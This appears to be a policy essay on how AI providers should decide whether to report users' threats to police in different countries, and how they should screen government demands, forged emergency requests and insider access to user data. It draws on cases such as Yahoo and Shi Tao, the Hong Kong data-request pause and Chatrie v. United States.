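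A company can share user information with the police without opening its records to the rest of the government. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province has a good reason to want it, and OpenAI may have been wrong to refuse, but it was able to do so even though public opinion was firmly behind the government.

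A provider that deals with police directly has no one else to blame when it refuses a request. Once police have an employee's phone number, they will ring it with questions. OpenAI requires governments to submit all requests for user data through a single online system, and it should hold its Canadian contacts to that rule, so that they send reports but never answer informal enquiries. Other governments will notice the arrangement. After the next attack, ministers in a country that jails journalists could ask for the same contact points in the same words the Canadian ministers used, and OpenAI would need to have already published a reason for refusing.

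A clearing house would spare each company from having to assess nearly 200 countries alone, which a small provider cannot do well. Child protection offers a partial model, in which OpenAI reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews each report and sends it to police. For threats of violence, a clearing house would have to work within minutes at any hour. It would also hold the most alarming private conversations from every provider in one place, and the state that hosted it could order it to hand them over. A clearing house that kept only the country assessments and a list of verified police contacts seems better, because it would have little worth seizing. Providers would send the conversations to police themselves.

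### Onward transfer

Whichever route the provider picks, the first recipient can pass the report on. A case that did not involve AI shows the danger. In 2002 US officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, as he changed planes in New York, and sent him to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. A Canadian commission of inquiry found in 2006 that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had given American agencies inaccurate information describing him as an Islamic extremist, and that the Americans very likely relied on it. The commission found no evidence that he had committed any offence. Canada and the United States both had independent courts, but they did not prevent the transfer.

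The commission also found that the police had shared the information without their usual written limits on its use. A provider can attach similar limits to a referral, such as asking the police not to send the report abroad, or to an intelligence or immigration agency, without consulting the provider first. The police can ignore the condition, but in a law-abiding country it at least gives an honest officer grounds to refuse a colleague who asks for the report. For the exile in Germany, such a condition may be the main thing that keeps his name from the minister he threatened.

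Sending less information is more reliable, because an agency can't pass on what it never received. Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies send only relevant excerpts and the necessary identifying details, and that police who want more should seek it through legal process. The excerpt should leave out people the user only mentions, since a conversation that contains a threat against a minister might also name friends who attended a protest.

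### Sorting countries

A provider that reports to some police forces and not others needs criteria for choosing between them. OpenAI has something similar for its government customers. In its principles for national security partnerships, it prioritises partners who will use its technology lawfully and accountably, and it leaves hard decisions to governments that act "within democratic rule-of-law frameworks". It has published no equivalent test for the reports it sends unprompted. On paper, the human-rights check in OpenAI's policy on requests applies when a government asks for a conversation, but not when the company volunteers the same conversation.

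Extradition law offers a better starting point, because judges have long had to decide when it is safe to hand a person to another state. Many treaties bar extradition for political offences, and many courts refuse it where the person faces torture or execution. A state that receives someone may usually prosecute only the offence for which it received them. Adapted to information, the main questions would be these:

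- Would an independent court review an arrest that followed from the report?
- Does the state handle threats against officials as ordinary crimes, or through special courts and security police?
- Is the user likely to face torture, or a charge that carries the death penalty?
- Could the report expose the user or others under laws against dissent, blasphemy or homosexuality?
- Does the state pursue its critics abroad?

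Whether a provider should report to a country's authorities depends on the user as well as the country. A rule against reporting to any country with the death penalty would exclude the United States and Japan, although neither executes people for written threats. Iran is different, since its offence of "waging war against God" can carry death. More than 60 countries criminalise gay sex. If a man in one of them threatens to kill his boyfriend, sending the conversation to the police exposes both men to prosecution and may put the boyfriend in more danger than the threat does.

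A country's record of targeting people abroad matters even when the user lives somewhere safe, because it indicates how much its officials would want the report passed on to them. Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018, and Hong Kong's police have offered rewards for the arrest of exiled activists. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit reports on covert operations also wanted help discrediting Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government. A police force that does such work is a poor recipient for a report about an émigré.

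The provider could sort countries into three groups. It would report to police in the most reliable countries whenever the threshold is met, and would never report to police in the worst ones. In the countries between, its decision would depend on the target of the threat. Police there may properly investigate a man who plans to kill his ex-wife but be unable to deal fairly with someone who threatens the president. The provider should therefore report threats against private people in these countries and withhold threats against officials. It should also rate agencies separately, because a city police force and a secret service in the same capital can handle the same report very differently.

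Choosing the right authorities depends on identifying the user's country correctly. The provider infers location from signs such as an internet address, a phone number or a payment card, and people who fear their government are among the most likely to disguise their internet address. When the signs conflict, it is safest to assume the user is in the most dangerous of the possible countries. An attacker could exploit this by pretending to be somewhere repressive, but if the target is in a country with reliable police, the provider can still tell the police there.

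### Using published indices

AI providers should take into account the country scores that several organisations publish each year. The World Justice Project, a non-profit, surveys households and lawyers for its Rule of Law Index. Freedom House, an American non-profit, has analysts rate political rights and civil liberties. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, combines the judgments of thousands of country experts.

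A country's overall rule-of-law score can hide a poor record on rights. In the 2024 Rule of Law Index, Hong Kong came 23rd out of 142 countries and territories, three places above the United States. The index also measures public order, corruption and civil justice, and Hong Kong's strong results in these areas outweigh a much weaker one on fundamental rights. A provider that treated the top quarter of the table as safe could send reports about dissidents to Hong Kong's police. Providers should instead use the component scores on rights, limits on government power and criminal justice, and count a bad result on any of them against a country, however well it does on the others.

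The scores also lag behind events. Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, and the edition Freedom House published a month later covered 2020. Gradual decline is harder to detect than a coup. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government lowered the retirement age for judges in 2012, which forced out more than 200 judges and prosecutors at once. Freedom House's score for the country fell year after year, but its category stayed "Free" until the 2019 edition. A provider that relied only on the category would have learned of the problem seven years late.

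Researchers disagree about how much of such a decline is real. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, show little worldwide decline in democracy, and that the experts who rate countries may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers disputed this. The disagreement is mostly about global averages, so it does not undermine the ratings of the worst states, on which nearly everyone agrees. It matters most for the countries in the middle, which a provider will find hardest to place.

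Indices are probably most useful as a warning that a country may have changed. Staff should review its rating within days of a fall in a component score, or of an event such as a purge of judges, a state of emergency or a new law against critics. Providers should lower ratings quickly and raise them slowly, because they cannot recall a report but can send one later if the danger persists. They should review their home country in the same way. This is awkward for OpenAI, whose principles describe American laws and institutions as its most immediate framework, and any company will be reluctant to downgrade the government that regulates it. A company could at least stop sending reports about foreigners through that government's police.

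### One threat in four places

Suppose an adult user writes that they have bought a knife and will stab the deputy housing minister outside her office on Friday. The message contains a target, a means and a date, so it meets even a strict threshold. The provider's reviewers find it credible.

| Where the user and target are | Report to police | Who warns the target |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes, through a direct contact | The police |
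| France | Yes, to French police directly | The police |
| Hong Kong | Not by default | The provider, without identifying the user |
| A state without independent courts | No | The provider, unless the warning would give the user away |

In Canada, the provider sends the authorities the threatening passage, the account holder's name and their likely location, and asks them not to pass these abroad. It does much the same in France, where it may be legally required to. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life. The provider does not contact the FBI, because no American is involved. It could report through the French portal Pharos, which was built for public posts. A tip-off there had earlier led police to a man suspected of planning a mass killing in Bordeaux, according to The Connexion's *'Incel' man arrested on suspicion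 of planning mass murder in Bordeaux*. But that man had published a post, and Pharos may not be the best place to report private conversations.

Hong Kong's police could handle an ordinary stabbing, but because the target is an official, the security police might treat the plan as terrorism under the national security law of 2020, which lets mainland agencies take over some cases. The provider therefore warns the deputy minister's office that someone has threatened to attack her outside the building on Friday. If nobody responds and Friday is close, it could give the police the place and time, but not the user's name, so that officers can guard the door. The police will ask who wrote the message, and the provider should treat that question as a new government demand, subject to the usual checks.

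In a state without independent courts, even an anonymous warning about a threat to a deputy minister's life is risky. The security service may round up everyone with a grudge against the ministry, and if only five people knew where she would be on Friday, a warning that includes this detail practically identifies the user. The provider should still warn her if it can do so vaguely enough, since she has the same right to life as anyone else. If it can't, and the likely consequence is torture, it should withhold the warning, though reasonable people will disagree with that decision.

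Providers can take measures directed at the user in any country. OpenAI says that it closes the accounts of users who plan violence, bans their other accounts and offers local crisis resources. In April it announced a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify when they may need support. A call from a friend that evening may do more good than a ban, especially as the Tumbler Ridge attacker used another account. Instead of closing the account at once, the provider could restrict it, so that the chatbot refuses to help with the attack but keeps trying to calm the user down. The provider should check who runs a crisis line in a repressive country before recommending it.

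American law makes it too hard for providers to warn the target of a threat directly. The emergency exception does not cover a call to a deputy minister in another country, and the Stored Communications Act defines "contents" to include the substance of a message as well as its exact words. A provider would probably have to rely on users' consent to its terms of service. Cheon and colleagues point out that the federal health privacy rules allow disclosure to the target of a threat. Congress could add a similar exception for providers, and until then companies should state in their terms that they may warn a person whom a user threatens to kill.

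### Less protection in repressive states

One objection to this policy is that it gives people in repressive states, who are already worse off because of their government, less protection from violence than Canadians get. The loss is modest for officials, who have guards and police protection, but more serious for a woman whose husband is planning to kill her. That is why the type of target matters in the middle group of countries, where the provider would report the husband. In the worst states the provider would not report him. It could warn the wife directly if it could find her, but a warning would protect her less than his arrest.

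Still, a report protects people better in some countries than in others. In the illustrative figures for a billion users, careful review produced about twelve mistaken reports for every real planner. In Canada, those twelve people might each have an unpleasant conversation with an officer. Where police beat suspects until they confess, several of the twelve may go to prison, and the real planner may be no more likely to be caught than they are. Such police also tend to prioritize threats against powerful people, so much of the benefit would go to those who need protection least.

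These arguments weaken the objection but don't refute it. If nearly every planner went on to kill, twelve mistaken reports might be justified even in quite a bad country, and nobody has published the figures needed to judge this. A provider can partly make up for the reports it withholds by spending more on protections that don't depend on the police, such as reviewers who speak the local language and partnerships with women's shelters. Over enough years, though, it will probably learn of a death that a report could have prevented. It should record every report it withholds because of the country, with the reason, so that it can check later whether the country's rating was right.

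## Answering government demands for user data

A provider that never reports a user to the police may still receive an order for that user's conversations. Suppose a student uses a chatbot to plan a banned march, and the provider does not report the student. A week later, the police find a leaflet with an email address on it and order the provider to hand over the matching account. The provider must respond, and in many countries refusing is a crime.

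Internet companies faced government demands for user data long before chatbots existed. The best-known method for handling them comes from the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a group of companies, civil society groups, investors and academics launched in 2008. Its *Principles on Freedom of Expression and Privacy* commit member companies to protect users against government demands that conflict with international human-rights standards, and its *Implementation Guidelines* set out how to do so.

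### Screening a demand

Screening starts by checking which company a demand is addressed to, because a large provider is usually a group of companies under different laws. OpenAI, for example, has a US company and an Irish one. A demand sent to the wrong company has no legal force until the sender goes through the right channel. GNI also asks members to read a government's jurisdiction narrowly, such as by limiting compliance to users within that country. This would protect the student only after they had fled abroad.

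The provider then looks at the form of the demand. GNI members ask for a written communication that explains the legal basis, names the agency, and gives the official's name, title and signature. Where the law permits oral demands, or in an emergency, they keep their own record. If a demand names a law, a court can later check the demand against it. Officials tend to prefer making improper demands by telephone. The Guidelines also tell companies to plan for governments that use proxies to avoid legal procedure. Impostors forge signatures, so a signature doesn't prove that a demand is genuine.

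The GNI texts define the rule of law as including independent legal institutions and call on companies to assess whole markets against that standard, but they contain no test of whether the issuer of an individual demand is independent. A provider can test this by asking whether the person who signed the demand could have refused. A judge with secure tenure could have, but an investigator in a security ministry who approves the ministry's own orders probably could not.

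The texts don't mention political offences either. The closest provision lets members challenge demands that appear inconsistent with human-rights standards. Extradition law is again more useful, because its courts distinguish offences that are political by nature, such as treason and sedition, from ordinary crimes committed for political reasons. Where courts are weak, a provider can refuse demands about the first kind almost automatically. Cases are harder when a government charges its critics with tax fraud or, in China, with "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". The provider can learn little from the charge, so it should ask what the user allegedly did. If the police say that the student committed fraud, an honest investigator can name a victim and an amount.

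If the demand passes all of these checks, the company still interprets it narrowly under the Guidelines. An order for "all records" about an account might yield a name and a registration date, and an order covering one week yields only that week's records. This limits speculative searches, but it does little to protect the student, because a name is all the police need.

If the demand fails a check, a member can ask officials to clarify or change it, seek help from other authorities, human-rights bodies or civil society groups, or go to court. GNI accepts that challenging every bad demand is "neither practical nor desirable", and lets companies choose cases based on factors such as severity, cost and chance of success. This makes more sense for lawsuits than for refusals, which cost far less wherever a demand has no force until a court enforces it. The Guidelines do not separate the two,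 and a company that never challenged a demand could claim that no "appropriate" case had come up, although independent assessors review each member every two years.

### Yahoo and Shi Tao

The case that did most to bring about GNI shows that a demand in proper form can still serve political repression. In April 2004 Shi Tao, an editor at a business newspaper in Changsha, China, used a Yahoo account to send a New York website his notes on a Communist Party directive. The directive told journalists how to handle the coming fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Two days later the Beijing State Security Bureau gave Yahoo's Beijing office a written notice asking for the account's registration details, login times, internet addresses and relevant emails.

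Yahoo complied. According to the court's verdict, its data linked the account to an internet address that belonged to a telephone line in the newspaper's office. In April 2005 the court sentenced Shi Tao to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets.

Yahoo told the US Congress in 2006 that it had not known what the investigation was about. The following year the Dui Hua Foundation, an American human-rights group, published the notice, which named the suspected offence as illegally providing state secrets to foreign entities. Yahoo's general counsel apologised to Congress for not having corrected the earlier testimony, and the company settled a lawsuit brought by the families of Shi Tao and another prisoner. In 2008 Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and a group of non-profits and investors founded GNI. Shi Tao left prison in 2013.

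The notice would have passed a check of its form, because it was in writing, came from a real agency and cited a real offence. The other questions would have exposed the problem, because a security bureau had issued its own order, the offence was political, and the account name contained 1989, the year of the killings. But by the time the notice arrived, recognising the problem might not have been enough, because Yahoo's employees in Beijing could have gone to prison for refusing. The decision that mattered came earlier, when Yahoo chose to run an email service for Chinese users with staff and data within reach of Chinese police. For a case like this, the most valuable provision in the Guidelines is therefore probably the call for a human-rights assessment before a company enters a market where privacy has little protection.

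### The pause in Hong Kong

The Chinese government imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020. Within about a week, Facebook, Google, Twitter and several other companies said they had stopped processing requests for user data from the Hong Kong authorities. An individual request would have looked much the same as before, often with the same magistrates involved, but the law behind it had changed. Under new rules implementing that law, employees of a platform that ignored certain police orders faced up to six months in prison. The companies therefore reconsidered the whole jurisdiction instead of screening each request separately.

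Google went further in August, saying that Hong Kong's police would have to request user data through the US Justice Department under the two governments' legal assistance agreement. Hong Kong suspended that agreement the same month on Beijing's instructions, so the route Google had named was no longer available.

Despite the pause, Google produced some data for three of the 43 requests it received from Hong Kong in the second half of 2020. Two concerned human trafficking and came with warrants signed by a magistrate, and the third was an emergency involving a credible threat to life. Google said that it had handed over no content and that none of the three requests concerned national security.

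Google's approach looks sensible. It refused by default and made exceptions where the crime was plainly not political and the harm was serious. But some of the other 40 requests presumably came from officers investigating ordinary fraud or blackmail, and refusing those hurt innocent victims. Each exception also relied partly on the police's own description of the case.

Yahoo had not refused in Beijing, but the platforms could refuse in Hong Kong because their data was mostly held elsewhere and they acted almost together, which made it awkward to punish any one of them. There is no public sign that Hong Kong prosecuted a platform over the pause. AI providers could also act together by agreeing in advance what sort of event would make them all stop answering data requests.

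### Demands from other countries

Most demands that cross a border don't require this kind of courage from a company, because the law directs foreign police elsewhere. A foreign government normally needs a warrant from an American court to get the contents of conversations from a US company. However, the company may choose to give it basic account information such as a name, address, internet address and login history, according to lecture slides from Stanford. American law therefore gives the least protection against foreign police to the kind of record that identified Shi Tao. Under OpenAI's policy, its US company may make such disclosures directly in response to a foreign order if the order is valid and compulsory in the country that issued it and consistent with US law and human-rights norms.

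For contents, and for anything a company declines to volunteer, governments have four main routes.

| Route | Who reviews a request | Deadline | Protection against political requests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance treaty | Officials and a judge in the provider's country | None; often many months | Most treaties allow refusal for political offences | Long established |
| US CLOUD Act agreement | The requesting country's own authorities, then the provider | Set by the order | Only approved countries may use it, for serious crimes | UK since 2022, Australia since 2024 |
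| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Authorities in the issuing state, and sometimes in the provider's | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | The provider's state may refuse on narrow grounds | Applies since 18 August 2026 |
| UN cybercrime convention | The state that receives the request | No general one | A state may refuse if the aim is to punish political opinions | Signed by many states; needs 40 ratifications |

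Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, a foreign government sends its request to the US Justice Department, which takes it to a federal judge. The judge applies American standards, including probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the data is evidence of a crime. A dictatorship would struggle to show probable cause for the student's leaflet, which no American law forbids. But the process is slow. A review group that President Obama appointed estimated in 2013 that requests took about ten months on average. The delay frustrates police investigating real murders and gives governments a respectable reason to demand something faster.

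The CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster route. It allows the US government to make agreements under which a foreign country's police send orders straight to an American company, with no American judge involved. The attorney general, with the secretary of state's agreement, must first certify that the country's law protects privacy and civil liberties, and must review this every five years. Each order must concern a serious crime, identify a specific person or account and be open to review by a court or another independent authority. It may not target Americans or be used to infringe freedom of speech. Under the British agreement, the United Kingdom must also get American permission before using the data in a prosecution that raises free-speech concerns for the United States. British agencies issued about 20,000 orders in the first two years, nearly all to intercept live communications. At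 that volume nobody outside the British system can examine each order, so protection against abuse depends largely on how quickly the US government would end an agreement with a partner whose courts had deteriorated.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation goes further, because it applies among nearly all EU member states whatever the current state of their courts. A French judge can now send a European Production Order directly to a provider's representative in Ireland, a much shorter path than French police would have faced in the Strasbourg case a few months earlier. Only a judge or court can order a provider to hand over the contents of communications, and in general only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Prosecutors can order the disclosure of account details for any offence. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

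When an order seeks content, the issuing authority must normally notify the provider's state, which then has ten days, or 96 hours in an emergency, to refuse. It may refuse to protect press freedom or a legal privilege, or because the order would manifestly breach fundamental rights. It may also refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, unless the offence is on a list of serious ones.

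The Regulation is weakest in its exception to this notice rule, under which the issuing authority does not have to notify anyone if the crime took place in its own country and the suspect lives there. Governments wanted the exception because it covers most ordinary policing, but it also covers a government pursuing its own critics at home. The European Commission's 2018 proposal would have let a provider object when an order manifestly violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under the final text, a provider can raise only narrower problems, such as a conflict with press freedom or with the law of a country outside the EU. It is also unclear whether the Regulation covers chatbots, because it applies to services that process users' data only if storage is a "defining component" of what they offer, though a chatbot that remembers years of conversations may well qualify.

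The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, would connect far more governments. Despite its name, it obliges states to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy would qualify, with a maximum of fifteen years. A state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, and a separate article bars interpreting the treaty as permission to suppress human rights. In August 2024, Iran called a vote to delete that provision and lost heavily.

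These protections help only a government that wants to refuse a request. If both governments are willing to cooperate, a provider with offices in the receiving country would face a local order that was valid on its face. More than 60 states signed the treaty when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. It takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it, which usually takes several years.

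### Warrants for American conversations

For police within the United States, the main legal question is whether they need a warrant to read a chatbot conversation. The Stored Communications Act protects the contents of "electronic communications". Pfefferkorn argues that these include prompts, even though only a machine receives them, because courts have for over 20 years treated the traffic between a visitor and a website, which also has a computer on the other end, as electronic communications. Pell and Salgado reach the same conclusion from the Act's legislative history.

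The government's conduct fits this argument. Federal agents served warrants on OpenAI for ChatGPT data and on xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, for a known suspect's prompts. But Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent in the OpenAI case may simply have copied a standard form, and the practice is not legally binding. The Act does not require a warrant for all contents, so the claim that police always need one rests partly on the Constitution, and federal courts had not ruled on that question by May 2026.

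Until courts settle the matter, users' protection depends largely on company policy. OpenAI's US company requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. Anthropic promises only to insist on "valid legal process", such as a subpoena or a warrant, and doesn't specify which kinds of data each one covers. Its report on government requests gives a search warrant as the example for content, so the company may well apply OpenAI's rule without having written it down. xAI's guidelines, which now appear under the name SpaceXSI, require "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" for all non-public information. A police officer could read this as allowing a subpoena for a user's prompts.

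The three policies also differ in what they let a company refuse. Only OpenAI's makes consistency with human-rights norms a condition of compliance. Anthropic reserves the right to reject vague or overly broad requests, and it generally refers agencies seeking data on a business customer to that customer. A newspaper or campaign group that uses Claude through its own contract would then get a chance to fight the demand itself. xAI also won't process vague or overly broad requests. It requires the signature of someone with power to issue compulsory orders and, as the best way to expose a political case, an explanation of how the data bears on the investigation.

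A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, objects that Anthropic promises less in its privacy policy than on its page about government requests, and warns that the weaker text will apply when the company is under pressure. Anthropic could fix this by putting the stronger promise in the privacy policy. OpenAI has the same problem with the two versions of its referral rules.

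The published figures give only a rough idea of how strictly the companies screen requests. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic handed over data in 7 of 20 requests for account information and in both requests for content. OpenAI did so in 146 of 224 requests for account information. Anthropic may be stricter, or it may have received unusually weak requests. Neither company publishes its reasons for refusing.

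### Warrants for everyone who typed a prompt

An ordinary warrant covers a named suspect's data. Police can also start without a suspect and ask a company to identify everyone who was near a crime scene or searched for a certain phrase. Lawyers call these requests reverse warrants, and AI providers hold data that is very well suited to them.

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI was a narrow example of this kind. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how the administrator of child sexual abuse websites quoted some ChatGPT prompts and replies to an undercover agent. Investigators asked OpenAI for the account behind one specific prompt and two long, distinctive responses, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited because it was very unlikely to match an innocent user. By contrast, a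 warrant for everyone who searched for a street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza courier.

In a political case, though, requiring a warrant to be narrow doesn't protect the user. If the student's leaflet contains three paragraphs that a chatbot wrote, the police could ask which account received them, and the answer would be a single name. That warrant would be as narrow as the one for the abuse sites and differ only in the offence, so a provider that screened only for breadth would comply with it.

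Government demands for user data can grow quickly. In 2016 Google received its first geofence warrant, which covers every phone within a marked area. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), and geofence warrants came to make up over a quarter of all the US warrants it received. In July 2025 Google moved the location records onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants.

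*Chatrie* began with a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019. Police had no suspect and got a warrant for location data from phones within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. Google produced anonymous data for 19 devices, the police narrowed the list, and Google then gave them three names. One was Okello Chatrie, who argued that the process had violated the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars unreasonable searches.

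On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled that the police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's data, because people reasonably expect their location records to stay private even when a company stores them. The government had relied on an older rule that people lose this protection for information they hand to a third party, such as the numbers they dial. The Court replied that a phone user does not share private information in that sense "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Five justices joined this reasoning and a sixth agreed with the result. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and left the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to judge each of the warrant's steps.

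The decision does not mention chatbots, but it helps their users. The Court compared location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users regard as private even when a company stores them. A conversation with a chatbot seems at least as personal. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, a guide from the criminal defence lawyers' association whose staff litigated the case, argues that prompts are not materially different from search queries and deserve the same protection. State courts had split over search queries before the ruling. Colorado's supreme court held that they were private, and Pennsylvania's disagreed. Pfefferkorn predicted before the decision that it would not settle the question for AI, because many lower courts had read the Court's last major ruling on digital data narrowly.

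Even a generous reading of *Chatrie* would only bring reverse warrants before a judge, who could still approve them. OpenAI's rule that a demand must unambiguously identify the account could stop the broadest of these warrants. OpenAI decides whether a prompt can count as identifying an account. It accepted one prompt and two responses in the first case, and it should publish what broader demands it would accept.

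### Subpoenas against critics

From 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), used administrative subpoenas to identify people who criticised ICE or tracked its agents online. An agency can issue these orders for records without a judge, but it has to ask a court to enforce them if a company ignores them. Frenkel and Isaac (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that Google, Reddit, Discord and Meta had received hundreds of these subpoenas within months, and that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some.

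The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) subpoenaed the data of a retired man in Philadelphia after he emailed a government lawyer to ask for "common sense and decency" in an immigrant's case, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics* (2026). He went to court, and the department withdrew the subpoena before a judge could rule.

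According to Military.com's *Lawsuit* (2026), the government justified another subpoena by citing an investigation into threats against ICE officers and the publication of their personal details. Some posts may have warranted an investigation, but it is harder to see how that reason covers a polite email. The legal basis was also odd, because for many of these orders the department relied on a customs statute meant for records about imported goods, a practice its own inspector general had criticised after a similar episode in 2017.

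The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, has listed the demands that became public. In 10 of its 15 entries, the government withdrew the demand, usually after the user sued or the company objected. In three, the company handed over the data. Google did so for a foreign student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest, PayPal for a racial justice group in Minnesota, and T-Mobile, on the day the department issued the order, for a journalist and others. The other two were unresolved. No entry records a judge ordering a company to comply.

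As EFF points out, such subpoenas usually become public only when a user learns of one and fights it or a company reports it. The list therefore leaves out most of those that companies quietly obeyed, so it doesn't show that two thirds of all such subpoenas fail. It is better evidence that the government didn't want a court to rule on these orders, which suggests that companies could have refused many more of them at little risk.

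A company can object to a demand for user data and still leave its users exposed. In September 2025 ICE asked Meta to identify the people behind accounts that tracked immigration raids in Pennsylvania. Meta's staff told the agency that it lacked the legal authority to ask, according to records EFF obtained through a lawsuit. Two weeks later Meta told the users that it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. They did, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and ICE withdrew the demand in January 2026. A company that believes a demand is unlawful should not leave its users to find a lawyer in ten days. Twitter took a better course in 2017, when the Department of Homeland Security tried to unmask an account that criticised its immigration policy. Twitter sued, and the department withdrew the subpoena a day later.

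None of the listed cases is known to involve chatbot records. But authorities could easily use the same kind of subpoena on an AI provider, because these subpoenas cover names, addresses and login records. OpenAI's policy allows it to disclose such data without a warrant if the order is valid and enforceable, and a customs subpoena for a protester's name is arguably neither. An AI provider could remove the doubt by announcing that it will not act on any administrative subpoena about political speech until a court orders it to.

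That promise would not cover grand jury subpoenas, which prosecutors used in two of EFF's cases to replace a withdrawn subpoena. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that investigates crimes in secret, and prosecutors can demand records on its behalf. Courts are much more reluctant to block these subpoenas, and the company may be ordered not to tell the user. The Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) reports that, according to the ACLU, the government had issued dozens of them to identify ICE's critics by December 2026. The ACLU has asked a court to stop them, arguing that the administration is abusing the grand jury process.

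## Forged requests, planted employees and threats to staff

A government that expects a provider to refuse its demands has other ways to get the data. It can invent an emergency, recruit someone inside the company, or threaten staff who would otherwise refuse. Careful screening of legal documents does little to stop these tactics.

### Emergencies that do not exist

An officer who wants a warrant has to swear to the facts before a judge, and lying can end the officer's career. No judge reviews an emergency request before it is sent, so an employee who fears that someone may die has little evidence beyond the officer's message.

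Criminals exploited this in mid-2021, when Apple and Meta, which owns Facebook, gave impostors customers' home addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, according to Bloomberg's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022). The impostors are thought to have sent their requests from hacked police email accounts in several countries. The chat service Discord also handed over data. It had checked that the police account was genuine, but a hacker was using it.

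These impostors mostly wanted to defraud or harass people. SoyaCincau, summarising a later Bloomberg report, writes that they also used the data to blackmail and sexually extort users, including minors. There is no public evidence that a government has used this method, but a security service would find it easier than the hackers did. It can have a real police force in its own country send the request, and it may need only an exile's address and phone number.

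Companies can't simply stop answering emergency requests. Meta received 21,700 of them in the first half of 2021, about 120 a day, and provided some data in 77% of cases. Most of those emergencies were probably real. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security firm Unit 221B, told Bloomberg she had often seen companies' safety teams save lives because the law let them act quickly.

Forged requests continued after the 2021 cases. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned that criminals were increasingly selling access to government email accounts for sending such requests, and that one seller claimed to have accounts from more than 25 countries. PayPal had turned down a forged request about a supposed child-trafficking case. But Charter Communications, an American internet provider, took only minutes to give a customer's name and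 home address to someone posing as a Florida police officer, according to TechSpot.

### Checking an emergency request

Discord's mistake was to check the sender through the channel that the hacker controlled. The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact the agency it supposedly came from. A provider should do this for every request, using a register of agencies and phone numbers that it has compiled and tested itself, never a number given in the request. The world has tens of thousands of police agencies, which is another reason for a clearing house to keep one list of verified contacts for all providers.

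A second employee from another team should also approve the release, because someone who has just spent ten minutes on the phone with a desperate-sounding officer will find it hard to doubt the story. The extra step takes a few minutes, which matters in a kidnapping, but AI providers handle so few emergency requests that they can keep trained people on call. OpenAI received 28 in the first half of 2026, about one a week, and Anthropic reported none in the second half of 2025.

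If the user's conversations show that someone is in danger, an AI provider can also send the relevant part to a contact it has already verified at the police force where that person is, instead of replying to whoever sent the request. This keeps the information from impostors and causes honest officers very little inconvenience.

These checks don't work when a real officer lies. Between 2003 and 2006 the FBI gave American phone companies more than 700 letters that claimed an emergency and often promised that a subpoena would follow. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that in many cases there was no emergency and nobody had asked for a subpoena. The FBI used one such letter to get the phone records of reporters at the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Some phone company employees worked inside the FBI's own offices, which probably made it harder to refuse agents'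 requests.

Only a review after disclosure would catch a false claim of emergency. A few days after each release, an employee who had no part in it should ask the agency how the emergency ended and request any court papers the agency has since obtained. If the agency can't give a sensible answer, the provider should stop accepting its emergency requests and require warrants. The review comes too late to protect the user whose data was released, but it makes lying again harder for the agency.

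### Employees who look up critics

Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships for the Middle East at Twitter's San Francisco headquarters from 2013 to 2015 (Collins, 2026, *Justices to hear argument on whether a crime’s “contemplated effects” can expand*). Prosecutors said a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch and several hundred thousand dollars, and that he looked up the private details of an account that criticised the royal family. They accused a colleague, engineer Ali Alzabarah, of opening the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Neither man's job required such access.

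According to prosecutors, Saudi police had also sent Twitter emergency requests for at least 33 of the accounts that Alzabarah accessed. The kingdom therefore seems to have been requesting user data openly while also obtaining it secretly through him. If Twitter's legal team refused some of those requests, the refusals may not have protected any of the users.

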